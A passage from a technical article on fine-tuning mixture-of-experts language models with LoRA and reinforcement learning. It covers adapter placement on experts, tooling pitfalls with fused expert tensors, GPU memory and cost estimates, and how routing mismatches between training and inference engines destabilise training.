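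Thinking Machines suggests that attention-only LoRA may be weak because it leaves out the layers with the most parameters. Early in fine-tuning, those layers usually have the most influence on how the model changes, so LoRA should behave like full fine-tuning only if it covers them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the experts contain 95% of the parameters. The argument is less clear-cut for a sparse model like this one, because each token uses only a sixteenth of the experts.

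The same post is often cited for its finding that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, even at rank 1. Those comparisons used two dense models, Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems and Qwen3-8B on a third.

The theoretical argument is that one rollout with a right-or-wrong grade gives the model about one bit of information. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each provides about 320,000 bits, and even rank-1 adapters on Llama have 3 million parameters. But capacity alone is not sufficient. Attention-only LoRA trailed in reinforcement learning too, even though by this count rank-1 attention adapters on Qwen3-30B-A3B would be large enough. The argument also doesn't cover routing changes, which can destabilise a sparse model whatever the adapter's capacity. Thinking Machines lists how to apply LoRA to sparse layers as an open question.

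### Why rarely selected experts learn little

Like the expert itself in full fine-tuning, an expert's adapter learns only from the tokens routed to it. For an adapter $B_iA_i$ on one of expert $i$'s matrices, the gradient of the loss with respect to $B_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial B_i} = \sum_{t\,:\,i \in S_t} g_{t,i}\; \delta_{t,i}\,(A_i x_{t,i})^{\top}$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of experts selected for token $t$, $g_{t,i}$ is the gate weight and $x_{t,i}$ is the matrix's input. The vector $\delta_{t,i}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output, computed as if the gate weight were 1. An expert that receives only low gate weights therefore gets a small gradient.

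In a batch of 8,192 tokens, a Qwen3 expert with a tenth of the average load receives 51 tokens, possibly all from a single text, so its gradient represents the rest of the dataset poorly. Adam can make this worse because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so even a small, noisy gradient can move the adapter noticeably.

*EPnG* (2026) argues that these sparse and uneven updates make it inefficient to give every expert the same adapter. The degree of inefficiency depends on the model. In *MoE-Sieve*, Manzoni (2026) counted expert selections in three models on ten datasets. The most-selected quarter of the experts in each layer received 53% of the selections in OLMoE, 43% in DeepSeek-MoE-16B and 37% in Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B. The last two have shared experts, which probably handle some of the general work.

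The imbalance is easy to miss when loads are added up by expert number across the whole model. Expert 12 in one layer is unrelated to expert 12 in another, so each total combines busy experts with idle ones. By Manzoni's measure, loads within a layer were four to five times as uneven as these totals.

The busiest experts also change with the task. In OLMoE, the 16 busiest experts were largely the same for two programming datasets, with a similarity of 0.83 (1 means identical sets). Between one of those datasets and Wikipedia text, the similarity was only 0.13. Experts selected for one dataset may therefore be the wrong ones for another.

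### Training only the experts a task uses

Wang, Chen and colleagues at DeepSeek-AI had already built a fine-tuning method on this pattern in *Let the Expert Stick to His Last* (2024). Their method, Expert-Specialized Fine-Tuning (ESFT), fully trains the relevant experts and freezes everything else. They ran about 130,000 tokens of training data through DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored each expert by its average gate weight or its share of the selections. In each layer, they then chose the highest-scoring experts until these made up 10% of the total score for gate weights, or 20% for selections. This usually meant 5–15% of the experts.

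With the second rule, ESFT trained 1.4 billion of the model's 15.7 billion parameters. It averaged 49.4 on mathematics, code and four specialist tasks, compared with 51.0 for full fine-tuning and 44.9 for rank-8 LoRA. Its score for general abilities fell from 62.4 before training to 61.5, compared with 58.8 after full fine-tuning. Replacing the chosen experts with random ones lowered the score on the trained tasks by 2.8 points.

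More recent methods apply LoRA to the selected experts instead of training them fully. Manzoni's MoE-Sieve runs the training data through the model once, then attaches adapters to the quarter of experts in each layer that the router chose most often, as well as to attention, the router and any shared experts. On OLMoE, this cut LoRA parameters from 311.5 million to 85.0 million and halved the training time. Across two models and three tasks, average accuracy stayed within one point of that from applying LoRA to every expert.

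HELLoRA works in almost the same way, but it counts how often the router selects each expert during a short LoRA run on 10% of the data, and it usually adds adapters to as many experts per layer as the router selects for one token. Wei and colleagues report that it trains 16–30% as many parameters as ordinary LoRA and matches or beats it on nearly every test. Unlike Manzoni, they conclude that not adding adapters to rarely used experts improves accuracy.

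Both studies report results for OLMoE on GSM8K, using the same rank, learning rate and number of epochs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Experts with adapters, per layer | Wei and colleagues | Manzoni |
|---|---|---|
| All 64 | 26.4 | 30.4 |
| 16 most selected | 29.7 | 30.4 |
| 8 most selected | 29.5 | 29.1 |
| 16 at random | – | 27.9 |
| 8 at random | 27.1 | 27.0 |

The studies agree closely on the results for eight experts but differ by four points on LoRA for all 64. HELLoRA's advantage over ordinary LoRA on this task therefore comes largely from a weak result for ordinary LoRA. The cause is unclear. Wei and colleagues used batches twice as large, but they did so for the selected experts too. On the two other models they tested, Mixtral-8×7B and DeepSeekMoE, HELLoRA led by about half a point on GSM8K, which is within the variation between runs. Its lead in code generation was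 3 to 5 points.

The safer conclusion is that adapting only the most heavily loaded quarter of the experts saves memory and time without losing accuracy. Choosing them by load matters, since random selections of the same size did worse in both studies.

*MoE$^2$-LoRA* criticizes adapting only selected experts because tokens still pass through the others, which have not been trained on the task. Manzoni's results suggest that this does little harm. With adapters on a selected quarter of OLMoE's experts, about 43% of the router's selections on GSM8K went to experts without adapters, but accuracy still matched that of LoRA on every expert.

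Another approach gives experts different ranks. *DR-LoRA* (2026) starts with small adapters, scores each expert's importance, and raises the rank of the experts that score highest. On OLMoE, with the same total rank, concentrating the increases on the top-scoring experts in each layer beat spreading them in proportion to the scores by 1.9 points. Assigning the increases at random beat a fixed rank by only 0.2 points.

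*Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (Marsili, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents ExpertLens, a method that selects experts without running any data. It takes the router's weight vector for each expert, which has the same length as a token vector, and multiplies it by the model's output matrix, as if the model were predicting a word from it. It then takes the ten highest-scoring tokens. If the model classifies at least nine of them as related to medicine, for instance, the expert counts as medical.

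ExpertLens was tested on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that also processes images. The model was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, then medicine, then satellite and aerial images. Training updated all the weights in the selected experts, the router, the attention projections and the output matrix, which together made up 22–47% of the model's parameters. The figures are percentage accuracy after each stage, averaged over three runs.

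| Method | Mathematics | Medicine | Remote sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertLens | 64.6 | 53.7 | 51.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 63.8 | 53.6 | 51.6 |
| Same number of random experts | 60.8 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
| LoRA | 55.8 | 52.0 | 49.4 |

LoRA's eight-point deficit in mathematics contrasts with Thinking Machines' finding that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. The deficit comes from only one comparison, at ranks 32 and 64, and LoRA results also depend on adapter placement and learning rate. But it is a reason not to assume that Thinking Machines' result on dense models holds for sparse ones.

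ExpertLens also needs much more memory than LoRA. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state for 22–47% of a 30-billion-parameter model takes up roughly 105 to 230 GB. Marsili and colleagues used four H200 GPUs.

None of these methods has been tried on a model the size of Qwen3-235B-A22B or DeepSeek-V3. The largest model in the experiments above is Mixtral-8×7B, with 47 billion parameters and only eight experts per layer.

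### The shared expert, attention and the router

An adapter on the shared expert gets a gradient from every token and is also small. In DeepSeek-V3, adapting the shared expert in every sparse layer adds 1.6 million parameters per unit of rank, compared with 410 million for adapting all the routed experts.

Wang and colleagues tested this placement with full training instead of LoRA. Training only the shared experts of DeepSeek-V2-Lite (450 million parameters) gave a score of 47.4 on the trained tasks, two points less than training the relevant routed experts. Training both gave 49.8, but general ability fell from 61.5 to 60.7. One would expect such a drop, because all text passes through the shared experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-120b have no shared experts, so this placement isn't possible for them.

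Evidence on combining placements is mixed. Thinking Machines found no benefit from adding attention adapters when all the experts had them. Wei and colleagues did find one when only eight experts per layer had adapters:

| Adapters on OLMoE | GSM8K | Code (first attempt) | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected experts | 26.5% | 17.1% | 98.4% |
| Selected experts and router | 28.0% | 17.1% | 97.5% |
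| Selected experts, router and attention | 29.5% | 17.9% | 99.1% |

Attention adapters may compensate for leaving the experts without adapters. Router adapters helped only in mathematics, although Wei and colleagues describe their benefit as consistent.

Training the router mattered far more in Marsili and colleagues' experiment. Training only the selected experts gave 52.2% in mathematics, and also training the router raised this to 63.4%. Freezing the router is otherwise the safer choice in reinforcement learning, but here it would have meant losing that improvement. Training the router may have helped because more than half of the experts were frozen, and a trainable router can send more tokens to the experts that are learning. There is less to gain from this rerouting when every expert has an adapter.

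### Experts stored as one tensor

A trainer who means to adapt the experts may end up with attention-only LoRA by accident. PEFT, Hugging Face's widely used LoRA library, normally attaches adapters to the linear layers whose names match a list in the `target_modules` setting. Version 5 of Transformers stores the experts in fused blocks that don't count as linear layers, so PEFT's search for linear layers skips them. According to *LoRA Fine-Tuning*, in the documentation for the VeOmni training framework, one three-dimensional block holds the gate and up matrices of all the experts in a layer, and a second holds the down matrices. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, these blocks measure 128 × 1,536 × 2,048 and 128 × 2,048 × 768.

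Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing Thinking Machines' results, recommends the setting `all-linear` to cover every weight matrix. Hugging Face confirmed that LoRA matched full fine-tuning with this setting on a dense 3-billion-parameter model. On a model with fused experts, the same setting can leave out layers that the guide says to include. Training then runs without an obvious error, and the loss may well fall.

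The number of trainable parameters, which most tools can print before training, shows whether the software has added adapters to the experts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B at rank 16, it should be about 840 million with adapters on attention and all the experts. If it is about 13 million, the software has skipped the experts. Safety researchers should also report this number, since adapter placement can confound comparisons between studies.

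PEFT can apply LoRA to the fused blocks if they are named in a separate setting, `target_parameters`. VeOmni accepts the old names of the gate, up and down matrices and finds the corresponding blocks for the models it supports. By default, it gives each expert its own adapter. It can also train one adapter shared by all the experts in a layer, which PEFT doesn't support natively. A shared adapter adds the same low-rank change to every expert's weights, so it can't change each expert differently. VeOmni publishes no accuracy comparison of separate and shared adapters.

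Adapters of the same rank can have different numbers of parameters in different tools. VeOmni trains separate adapters for the gate and up matrices, even though the two are stored as one merged matrix. A single adapter for the merged matrix would have 3,584 parameters per unit of rank instead of 5,632, because the two halves would share one $A$ matrix. This would reduce the total for the whole model from 51.9 million to 39.3 million parameters per unit of rank.

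Tools also compute the adapters differently. According to Unsloth, PEFT first multiplies $B$ by $A$ for every expert and adds the result to the frozen weights. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, this creates a temporary block of 201 million numbers for each of the three kinds of matrix, or 0.4 GB in 16 bits. Unsloth instead applies the two small matrices to the token vectors one after the other:

$$(W + BA)\,x = Wx + B(Ax)$$

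The result is the same apart from rounding, but the software doesn't build the large product, and it computes adapters only for the experts that each token selected. The temporary memory grows with the number of tokens, so the memory savings disappear at about 32,000 tokens. Unsloth says the savings in arithmetic end at about 16,000 tokens, but its formula gives about 9,000.

In Unsloth's benchmarks on an NVIDIA B200 GPU, rank-64 training took 81 GB of memory with Unsloth's method and 105 GB with the standard Transformers method. Unsloth's method was 1.7 times as fast on texts of 1,024 tokens and 1.1 times as fast on texts of 16,384. These are the vendor's own figures, though the arithmetic also implies that the speedup should shrink as texts get longer.

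With expert parallelism, VeOmni stores each expert's adapter on the same GPU as the expert, so the adapters need no separate communication between GPUs. A single adapter for the whole layer must be copied to every GPU in the group, and the GPUs then sum its gradients.

### Loading the adapters for inference

An adapter file contains named matrices, and the inference software must match each one to a weight in the model. Attention adapters rarely cause trouble because attention still consists of ordinary linear layers. Expert adapters can fail even when the file is in a standard format. For example, VeOmni saves its adapters in PEFT's format, and PEFT can open the file, but it drops the expert matrices as unexpected entries unless VeOmni's own expert code is also installed in the model. The model then runs with only the attention adapters, which were trained to work with the missing expert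 adapters.

Other programs may reject the file. In *Anyone have a solution for LoRA training of recent MoE models*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user describes training an adapter for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with an Unsloth-based recipe. The inference engine vLLM failed to load it, apparently because the two programs expected different layouts for the fused experts. The user then tried adapters on attention only, but the training loss stayed high. Both problems fit the evidence above, though this is one person's report and the diagnosis is a guess.

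Testing the whole path with a run of a few steps is worthwhile before paying for a long one. The user can compute the probabilities of the same few hundred tokens in the training software and the inference engine, with the adapter switched on in both. Small differences are normal, but if the inference engine's probabilities are closer to the original model's than to the training software's, part of the adapter is probably missing. Adding the adapters to the original weights and exporting a complete model avoids adapter format problems, but for Qwen3-30B-A3B it means storing 61 GB for every fine-tuned version instead of a 1.7 GB adapter at rank 16.

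## The hardware and GPU-hours that reinforcement learning needs

Reinforcement learning uses the inference engine at every step, so a run needs memory for the inference engine as well as the training engine, and it spends much of its time on generation.

### What has to fit in memory

The training engine needs the same memory as in ordinary fine-tuning, and the inference engine adds its own copy of all the weights.

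| Model | Training state, full update | Inference copy, 16-bit | Inference copy, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.7 TB | 1.34 TB | 0.67 TB |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 3.8 TB | 0.47 TB | 0.24 TB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.9 TB | 0.23 TB | 0.07 TB (released 4-bit version) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.49 TB | 0.06 TB | 0.03 TB |

For a full update of DeepSeek-V3, the inference copy of the weights adds 6% to 13% to the memory that the training state takes up. With LoRA, the training engine stores little more than the frozen weights, so a 16-bit inference copy nearly doubles the total memory.

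The inference engine also needs a cache. Attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, and the engine stores two vectors per layer for every earlier token (its key and value) so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B each vector has 512 numbers of 2 bytes, so the cache takes

$$2 \times 48 \times (512 + 512) = 98{,}304 \text{ bytes per token}$$

A response of 32,768 tokens, a common limit for mathematics, takes up 3.2 GB of GPU memory. Ma and colleagues calculate that 40 GB holds 437,000 tokens, enough for only 13 responses of that length. Most responses are shorter, and the average in their speed test was about 10,000 tokens, or 1 GB.

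Long responses take up memory in the training engine too. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes Prime Intellect's training of a sparse model with 106 billion total and 12 billion active parameters. Even when the software saved only each layer's output and recomputed the rest, a sequence of 48,000 tokens needed 18 GB for activations. Moving the saved outputs to CPU memory raised the maximum sequence length to 72,000 tokens and reduced speed by about 0.1%.

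Some algorithms need additional models. The version of GRPO in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI's report on its reasoning model, penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, the reference model's weights take up another 1.34 TB in 16 bits, though it needs no gradients or optimizer state. Trainers can leave out the reference model by setting the penalty to zero, as in *Every Step Evolves* (2025), a report on the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T.

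PPO also trains a value model, which predicts the final grade from an unfinished response and is usually about as large as the policy. For DeepSeek-V3, the value model could add a second training state of 10.7 TB. GRPO avoids the need for a value model by comparing rollouts for the same prompt.

When another model grades the responses, it can be larger than the policy. *DeepTrans* (2025), a study of machine translation, used eight GPUs with 96 GB each to grade responses with a compressed DeepSeek-V3 and eight more to train the policy. The run took 2,000 GPU-hours.

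### Shared or separate GPUs

The two engines can take turns on the same GPUs. DeepSeek-AI's system loads the weights needed for each phase (generation, scoring by models, and training) and moves them to CPU memory or disk before the next phase starts, so the GPUs only need enough memory for the largest phase. For a full update of Qwen3-30B-A3B on eight H100s, the training phase would take 488 of the 640 GB. In the generation phase, the weights would take 61 GB, leaving most of the rest for the cache.

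The drawback is that training can't start until generation ends, so a few very long responses can delay the whole step. *Every Step Evolves* describes a system that avoids this by generating up to a fixed budget of tokens, training on the completed responses and resuming the unfinished ones in the next step. This made generation about 2.5 times as fast and the whole step about 1.5 times as fast, which implies that generation had taken about 55% of each step's time.

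With separate GPUs, training and generation can run at the same time. Prime Intellect used 16 eight-GPU machines for training and 44 for generation, a split that Senghaas and colleagues chose for the best throughput. The generation machines keep using the old weights during training, because they would sit idle if they waited for new ones after every batch. When new weights arrive, the machines pause, load them and continue the half-finished responses. Without these mid-response updates, each step took more than twice as long.

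This arrangement produces stale data, since a single response can come from several versions of the model. Prime Intellect discarded any response that spanned more than eight versions. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using both modes, with one asynchronous stage of reinforcement learning and one in which generation and training alternate.

Sending the weights takes a small share of the time on a fast network. At InfiniBand's practical speed of 40 GB/s, a single link would take 1.5 seconds to send Qwen3-30B-A3B in 16 bits and 34 seconds to send DeepSeek-V3. Large clusters use many links in parallel. The Ring-1T system sends each inference GPU only the slices it stores, and its developers report that a trillion-parameter update takes less than 10 seconds. By comparison, a step in Prime Intellect's run lasted 25 minutes.

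The training machines in that run used FSDP, which is further evidence that sharding works for sparse models. Senghaas and colleagues also tried expert parallelism, but it lowered throughput. Their sequences of up to 65,536 tokens already gave every expert enough work, so exchanging tokens between GPUs only added delay.

### Full updates and LoRA updates

LoRA reduces most of these memory requirements. For Qwen3-30B-A3B with rank-16 adapters on every expert, the training engine needs about 75 GB before activations, compared with 488 GB for a full update. After each step, the trainer sends the inference engine 1.7 GB of adapter weights instead of 61 GB of model weights. A reference model needs no extra copy, because the frozen weights without the adapters are the original model.

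The saving in GPU-hours is much smaller. LoRA skips about a third of the arithmetic in training but none in generation, so if generation takes 55% of a step, LoRA shortens the step by at most 15%. With LoRA, a run can fit on fewer GPUs, but it then takes longer. LoRA may also learn less than a full update, as it did in Marsili and colleagues' experiment.

### Why generation needs large batches

A model generates each response one token at a time, so when few responses are in progress, the GPU spends more time reading weights from memory than doing arithmetic. The same happens with small batches in training.

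With a single response, Qwen3-30B-A3B benefits from its small number of active parameters. An H100 reads about 6.6 GB of weights per token, which takes 2 milliseconds. But different responses select different experts. If the router spreads tokens evenly, a batch of $B$ responses uses this share of the experts in a layer:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{8}{128}\right)^{B}$$

The share is 6% for one response, 64% for 16 and 98% for 64. At 64 responses, the GPU reads almost all 61 GB each time it adds one token to every response, which takes 18 milliseconds. A dense 30-billion-parameter model would take just as long, even though it does far more arithmetic, because arithmetic isn't the bottleneck yet.

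At the H100's rated speeds, the dense model's arithmetic would become the bottleneck at about 300 responses. Beyond that point the sparse model is faster. Its arithmetic would become the bottleneck only at about 4,700 responses, when each expert would process about 300 tokens at once. These estimates leave out the cache, which the GPU must also read for every token and which sparsity doesn't shrink.

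The cache also limits the size of the batch. After loading the 16-bit weights, an 80 GB GPU has 19 GB left, enough for about 19 responses of 10,000 tokens. Eight GPUs with a full copy each can therefore generate about 150 responses at once. If they divide the experts instead, they store each expert only once and have room for about 570. In both cases each GPU reads at most its whole 80 GB per token, which takes 24 milliseconds. Dividing the experts could therefore almost quadruple the output, though exchanging tokens between GPUs would reduce the gain.

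DeepSeek-AI applies the same idea on a larger scale. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* describes how DeepSeek-AI's service for users expands each expert-parallel group from 32 GPUs to 144 for generation. For reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-AI also spreads the experts over several machines and copies the busiest ones. An extra module predicts several tokens ahead, which speeds up the longest responses.

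The batch shrinks as shorter responses finish, so near the end a cluster may be generating only a handful of long responses, with most of its capacity idle. Adding GPUs doesn't help much, because each token depends on the one before it. At 50 tokens per second, a response of 32,768 tokens takes about 11 minutes.

### A worked cost example

For *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025), Zheng, Lin and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team trained a small sparse model, based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, on mathematics problems. Each gradient step used 1,024 responses, 16 for each of 64 problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per response. The inference engine ran in 8 bits and the training engine in 16. They estimate that each gradient step took 5 to 6 GPU-hours, so 1,000 steps take 5,000 to 6,000 GPU-hours.

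*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists Runpod's rental prices on 28 April 2026 as $2.49 an hour for an H100 and $2.69 for the SXM version, which is built for servers with fast links between GPUs. Zheng and colleagues don't name their GPU type, so the table is based on the assumption that their GPUs were about as fast as an H100. A seed is the number used to start a run's random number generator, and repeating the run with several seeds shows how much of a result is due to chance.

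| Run | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.49 | Cost at $2.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, one seed | 500–600 | $1,245–1,494 | $1,345–1,614 |
| 1,000 steps, one seed | 5,000–6,000 | $12,450–14,940 | $13,450–16,140 |
| 1,000 steps, three seeds | 15,000–18,000 | $37,350–44,820 | $40,350–48,420 |

Comparing two training methods doubles the cost in the last row, to roughly $75,000 to $97,000. These figures exclude testing the model, trying out settings and restarting runs that collapse, which can cost far more than the final run. Zheng and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours in all, which comes to at least half a million dollars at $2.49 per GPU-hour.

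The arithmetic of training accounts for little of the 5 to 6 GPU-hours. If responses average 10,000 tokens, as in Ma and colleagues' test, the six-operation rule gives 0.14 GPU-hours per gradient step at 400 TFLOP/s. Attention over long responses adds to this, but most of the time must go to generation and to GPUs running far below their rated speed.

That makes the figure sensitive to software and settings. Ma and colleagues timed Qwen3-30B-A3B at 482 seconds per step of 2,048 responses. They don't say how many GPUs they used, but their memory figures suggest 32 machines with eight GPUs each. If so, 1,024 responses took about 17 GPU-hours, three times Zheng and colleagues' estimate. A budget based on the lower figure should have a generous margin.

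### Published runs on larger models

The figures in this table come from the models' developers, except the GPU-hours for INTELLECT-3, which are calculated from the number of GPUs and the time per step. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is DeepSeek-V3's base model after reinforcement learning alone, and DeepSeek-R1 also had supervised training.

| Model | Total and active parameters | GPUs | Time | GPU-hours | Stated cost |
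|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 671B, 37B | 512 H800s | 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B, 37B | 512 H800s | about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 106B, 12B | 480 H200s | 25 minutes per step | 200 per step | – |
| Ring-1T | 1T, 50B | "thousands" | – | – | – |

DeepSeek-AI adds 5,000 GPU-hours for creating supervised training data, for a total of 147,000 GPU-hours and $294,000. The dollar figure assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour; at Runpod's $2.49, it would be $366,000. The total excludes the 2.8 million GPU-hours used earlier to train DeepSeek-V3 and the preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek-AI lists nothing for failed runs. The *DeepSeek-R1* report gives the length of the second run as both "about 4 days" and roughly 80 hours. Four full days would add 8,000 GPU-hours to the total.

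Each step of INTELLECT-3's training used 4,096 responses of up to 65,536 tokens and took 200 GPU-hours. That is 50 GPU-hours per 1,024 responses, about nine times Zheng and colleagues' figure. INTELLECT-3 has nearly four times as many active parameters, its length limit is twice as high, and some of its tasks involve searching the web or repairing software. One hundred steps would take 20,000 GPU-hours, or about $50,000 at the H100 price.

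The whole project, including supervised fine-tuning and trial runs, occupied 512 H200s for two months. If the GPUs ran continuously, they used about 740,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $1.8 million at the same price. GPU-hours also don't include the other computers a run may need. For example, Prime Intellect tested the code its model wrote in more than 4,000 isolated environments at once.

*Every Step Evolves* gives the batch size for Ring-1T's reasoning stage, 480 prompts with eight responses each, but describes the hardware too vaguely to estimate the cost. In July 2026, *Ring-Zero* reported reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained trillion-parameter model. Well-funded laboratories can therefore do runs of this size, but these reports give a small group little help in planning a budget.

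Based on memory requirements, a full update with separate 16-bit engines needs at least 54 GPUs with 80 GB each for Qwen3-235B-A22B and 27 for gpt-oss-120b. These counts exclude memory for activations and cache.

### What one eight-GPU machine can do

A machine with eight GPUs provides 192 GPU-hours a day. At 5 to 6 GPU-hours per step, it could run 32 to 38 gradient steps a day on Qwen3-30B-A3B. A pilot of 100 steps would take about three days, and 1,000 steps would take 26 to 31 days. Running 1,000 steps with each of three seeds would take about three months.

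A full update of this model should fit on eight H100s if the training and inference engines take turns using them. That would leave only 19 GB per GPU for activations, so long responses might require moving some activations to CPU memory. LoRA would leave plenty of memory free. Marsili and colleagues needed only four H200s to train selected experts in a model of this size.

With LoRA, gpt-oss-120b also fits in theory. Of the 640 GB available, the training engine would need 234 GB for the frozen weights and the inference engine 65 GB for the released 4-bit version. A 16-bit inference copy would also fit, but would leave less room for the cache. Qwen3-235B-A22B is at the limit because its 470 GB of frozen weights and a 235 GB inference copy in 8 bits together exceed 640 GB. The engines would have to take turns using the memory, or the training engine would have to use QLoRA. For either model,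 a group should time a few steps before starting a longer run.

The task can affect the GPU-hours needed more than the size of the model does. *Glasseek* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to search for information over many steps. One hundred gradient steps with 128 responses each took 1,536 GPU-hours, or about 120 per 1,024 responses. Zheng and colleagues' mathematics training used less than a twentieth as many GPU-hours per response, on a model more than three times the size. A machine with eight GPUs would need eight days for *Glasseek*'s 100 steps.

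Better grading can reduce the compute needed. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trained a research agent in 750 GPU-hours, or about four days on eight A100s, for $1,700. Training took 140 steps, compared with 1,900 for an earlier system that cost over $30,000, and the paper attributes the difference to more detailed scoring of each response. For ordinary small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports 240 to 288 GPU-hours per run on a single machine with four H200s.

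DeepSeek-V3 doesn't fit on a machine with eight H100s, even with 8-bit weights. The R1-Zero run used enough GPU-hours to occupy one such machine for almost a year and a half, and INTELLECT-3's recipe would complete about one training step a day on it.

For comparing training methods, several short runs on Qwen3-30B-A3B are a better use of the machine than one long run. At Zheng and colleagues' rate, the machine could complete three runs of about 350 steps each, with different seeds, in 30 days. Each run would process about 360,000 responses, nearly as many as Ma and colleagues' longest runs on the same model, which processed 2,048 responses in each of 180 steps.

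## Why routing destabilises reinforcement learning

Those budgets apply only if a run stays stable to the end, and runs on sparse models often don't. Accuracy can rise for 50 or 100 steps and then collapse. One reason is that the router may select different experts for the same token during generation and training, so the training engine computes gradients for a different set of experts from the one that generated the text.

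### How a rounding error changes the expert

In the first section's example, four experts had scores of 2.0, 0.9, 1.0 and −1.0, and the router selected experts 1 and 3. Suppose expert 2's score is 0.998 instead of 0.9. The router still selects expert 3 over expert 2, but by a margin of only 0.002. A second program with slightly different rounding might compute 0.999 for expert 2 and 0.997 for expert 3, and select expert 2 instead. If expert 3 returns (0, 2) and expert 2 returns (0, −2), these score differences of at most 0.003 change the layer's output from (2.92, 0.54) to (2.92, −0.54).

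In a dense layer, a tiny change in the input normally causes a tiny change in the output. A router either selects an expert or doesn't, so a tiny change usually has no effect on the selection, but occasionally has a large one when experts' scores are nearly tied. The next layer then receives a different vector, which can change its selection too if scores there are close. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on training software, points out that rounding can change the selection separately in every layer and for every token. Qwen3-30B-A3B makes 480,000 selections in a response of 10,000 tokens, so even if near-ties are rare per selection, they occur often.

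The engines load the same weights but add numbers in different orders, so they round differently. In BF16, for example, 1 + 0.003 rounds to 1, so adding 0.003 twice still gives 1. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and 1 + 0.006 rounds up to about 1.0078, the next BF16 number after 1. GPUs usually keep running sums in 32 bits, which shrinks these errors without removing them.

Ma and colleagues attribute the differences in order partly to kernels, the small GPU programs that carry out each operation. The software may choose a different kernel depending on the hardware, number format or batch size, which changes constantly in the inference engine as responses start and finish. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, add that generation handles tokens one at a time while training handles them in parallel, and that the two engines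 often divide the model among GPUs differently.

The inference engine may give different outputs for the same input, depending on what else is in the batch. Some kernels prevent this, but Zheng and colleagues note that trainers often switch them off because they are slower.

### How often the engines disagree

Ma and colleagues at Xiaomi and Peking University measured how often the training and inference engines selected different experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used the inference engine SGLang to answer 2,048 mathematics problems, which produced about 20 million response tokens, and then passed the same text through the training engine Megatron with the same weights. About 10% of router decisions differed. For 94% of tokens, the selection differed in at least one of the 48 layers, and on average it differed in about six layers per token.

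If each routing decision had an independent 10% chance of differing, over 99% of tokens would have at least one difference. The lower figure suggests that the differences cluster, with some tokens unaffected and others sent to different experts in many layers. One would expect this if an early difference causes later ones.

They also compared the probabilities that the engines gave each token. Let $\mu(t)$ be the inference engine's probability for token $t$, $\pi(t)$ the training engine's, and $T$ the set of response tokens. Their estimate of the divergence between the engines is

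$$D \approx \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left(\frac{\pi(t)}{\mu(t)} - 1 - \ln\frac{\pi(t)}{\mu(t)}\right)$$

Each term is zero when the engines agree and positive when they don't. A token with a probability of 0.60 in the inference engine and 0.59 in the training engine adds 0.00014 to the sum. A token with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25, respectively, adds 0.29, about 2,000 times as much. The average term was 0.0015 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 0.00064 for the dense Qwen3-8B.

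Ma and colleagues also counted "extreme tokens", whose probabilities differ between the engines by more than a chosen factor:

$$\max\left(\frac{\pi(t)}{\mu(t)},\ \frac{\mu(t)}{\pi(t)}\right) > \tau$$

The larger ratio between 0.60 and 0.25 is 2.4, so this token is extreme at $\tau = 2$. At thresholds above 2, extreme tokens were about ten times as common in the sparse model as in the dense one.

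Ma and colleagues separated the effect of routing from that of other rounding errors by repeating the comparison with the training engine made to use the experts that the inference engine had selected. They did this for four sparse models, two of which they had fine-tuned first. The table counts extreme tokens at $\tau = 2$.

| Model | Extreme tokens per million | With the same experts | Divergence | With the same experts |
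|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 254 | 6 | 0.00137 | 0.00070 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite (fine-tuned) | 2,250 | 216 | 0.00406 | 0.00117 |
| Mixtral-8×7B (fine-tuned) | 98 | 1 | 0.00103 | 0.00050 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 17 | 0.7 | 0.00037 | 0.00019 |

Making the engines use the same experts removed at least 90% of the extreme tokens and roughly half or more of the divergence. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the remaining divergence is close to that of the dense model. But divergence varies widely between sparse models. Moonlight's is lower than dense Qwen3-8B's even when the engines select experts separately, so sparse models don't always diverge more than dense ones. Shared experts don't explain the variation, because both Moonlight and DeepSeek-V2-Lite have them.

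*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the logits, the scores that a model turns into token probabilities. In a dense model, the differences between engines were small and bounded, as ordinary rounding would produce. In a sparse model, most differences were just as small, but a few were very large, and these became more common as the engines selected different experts in more layers.

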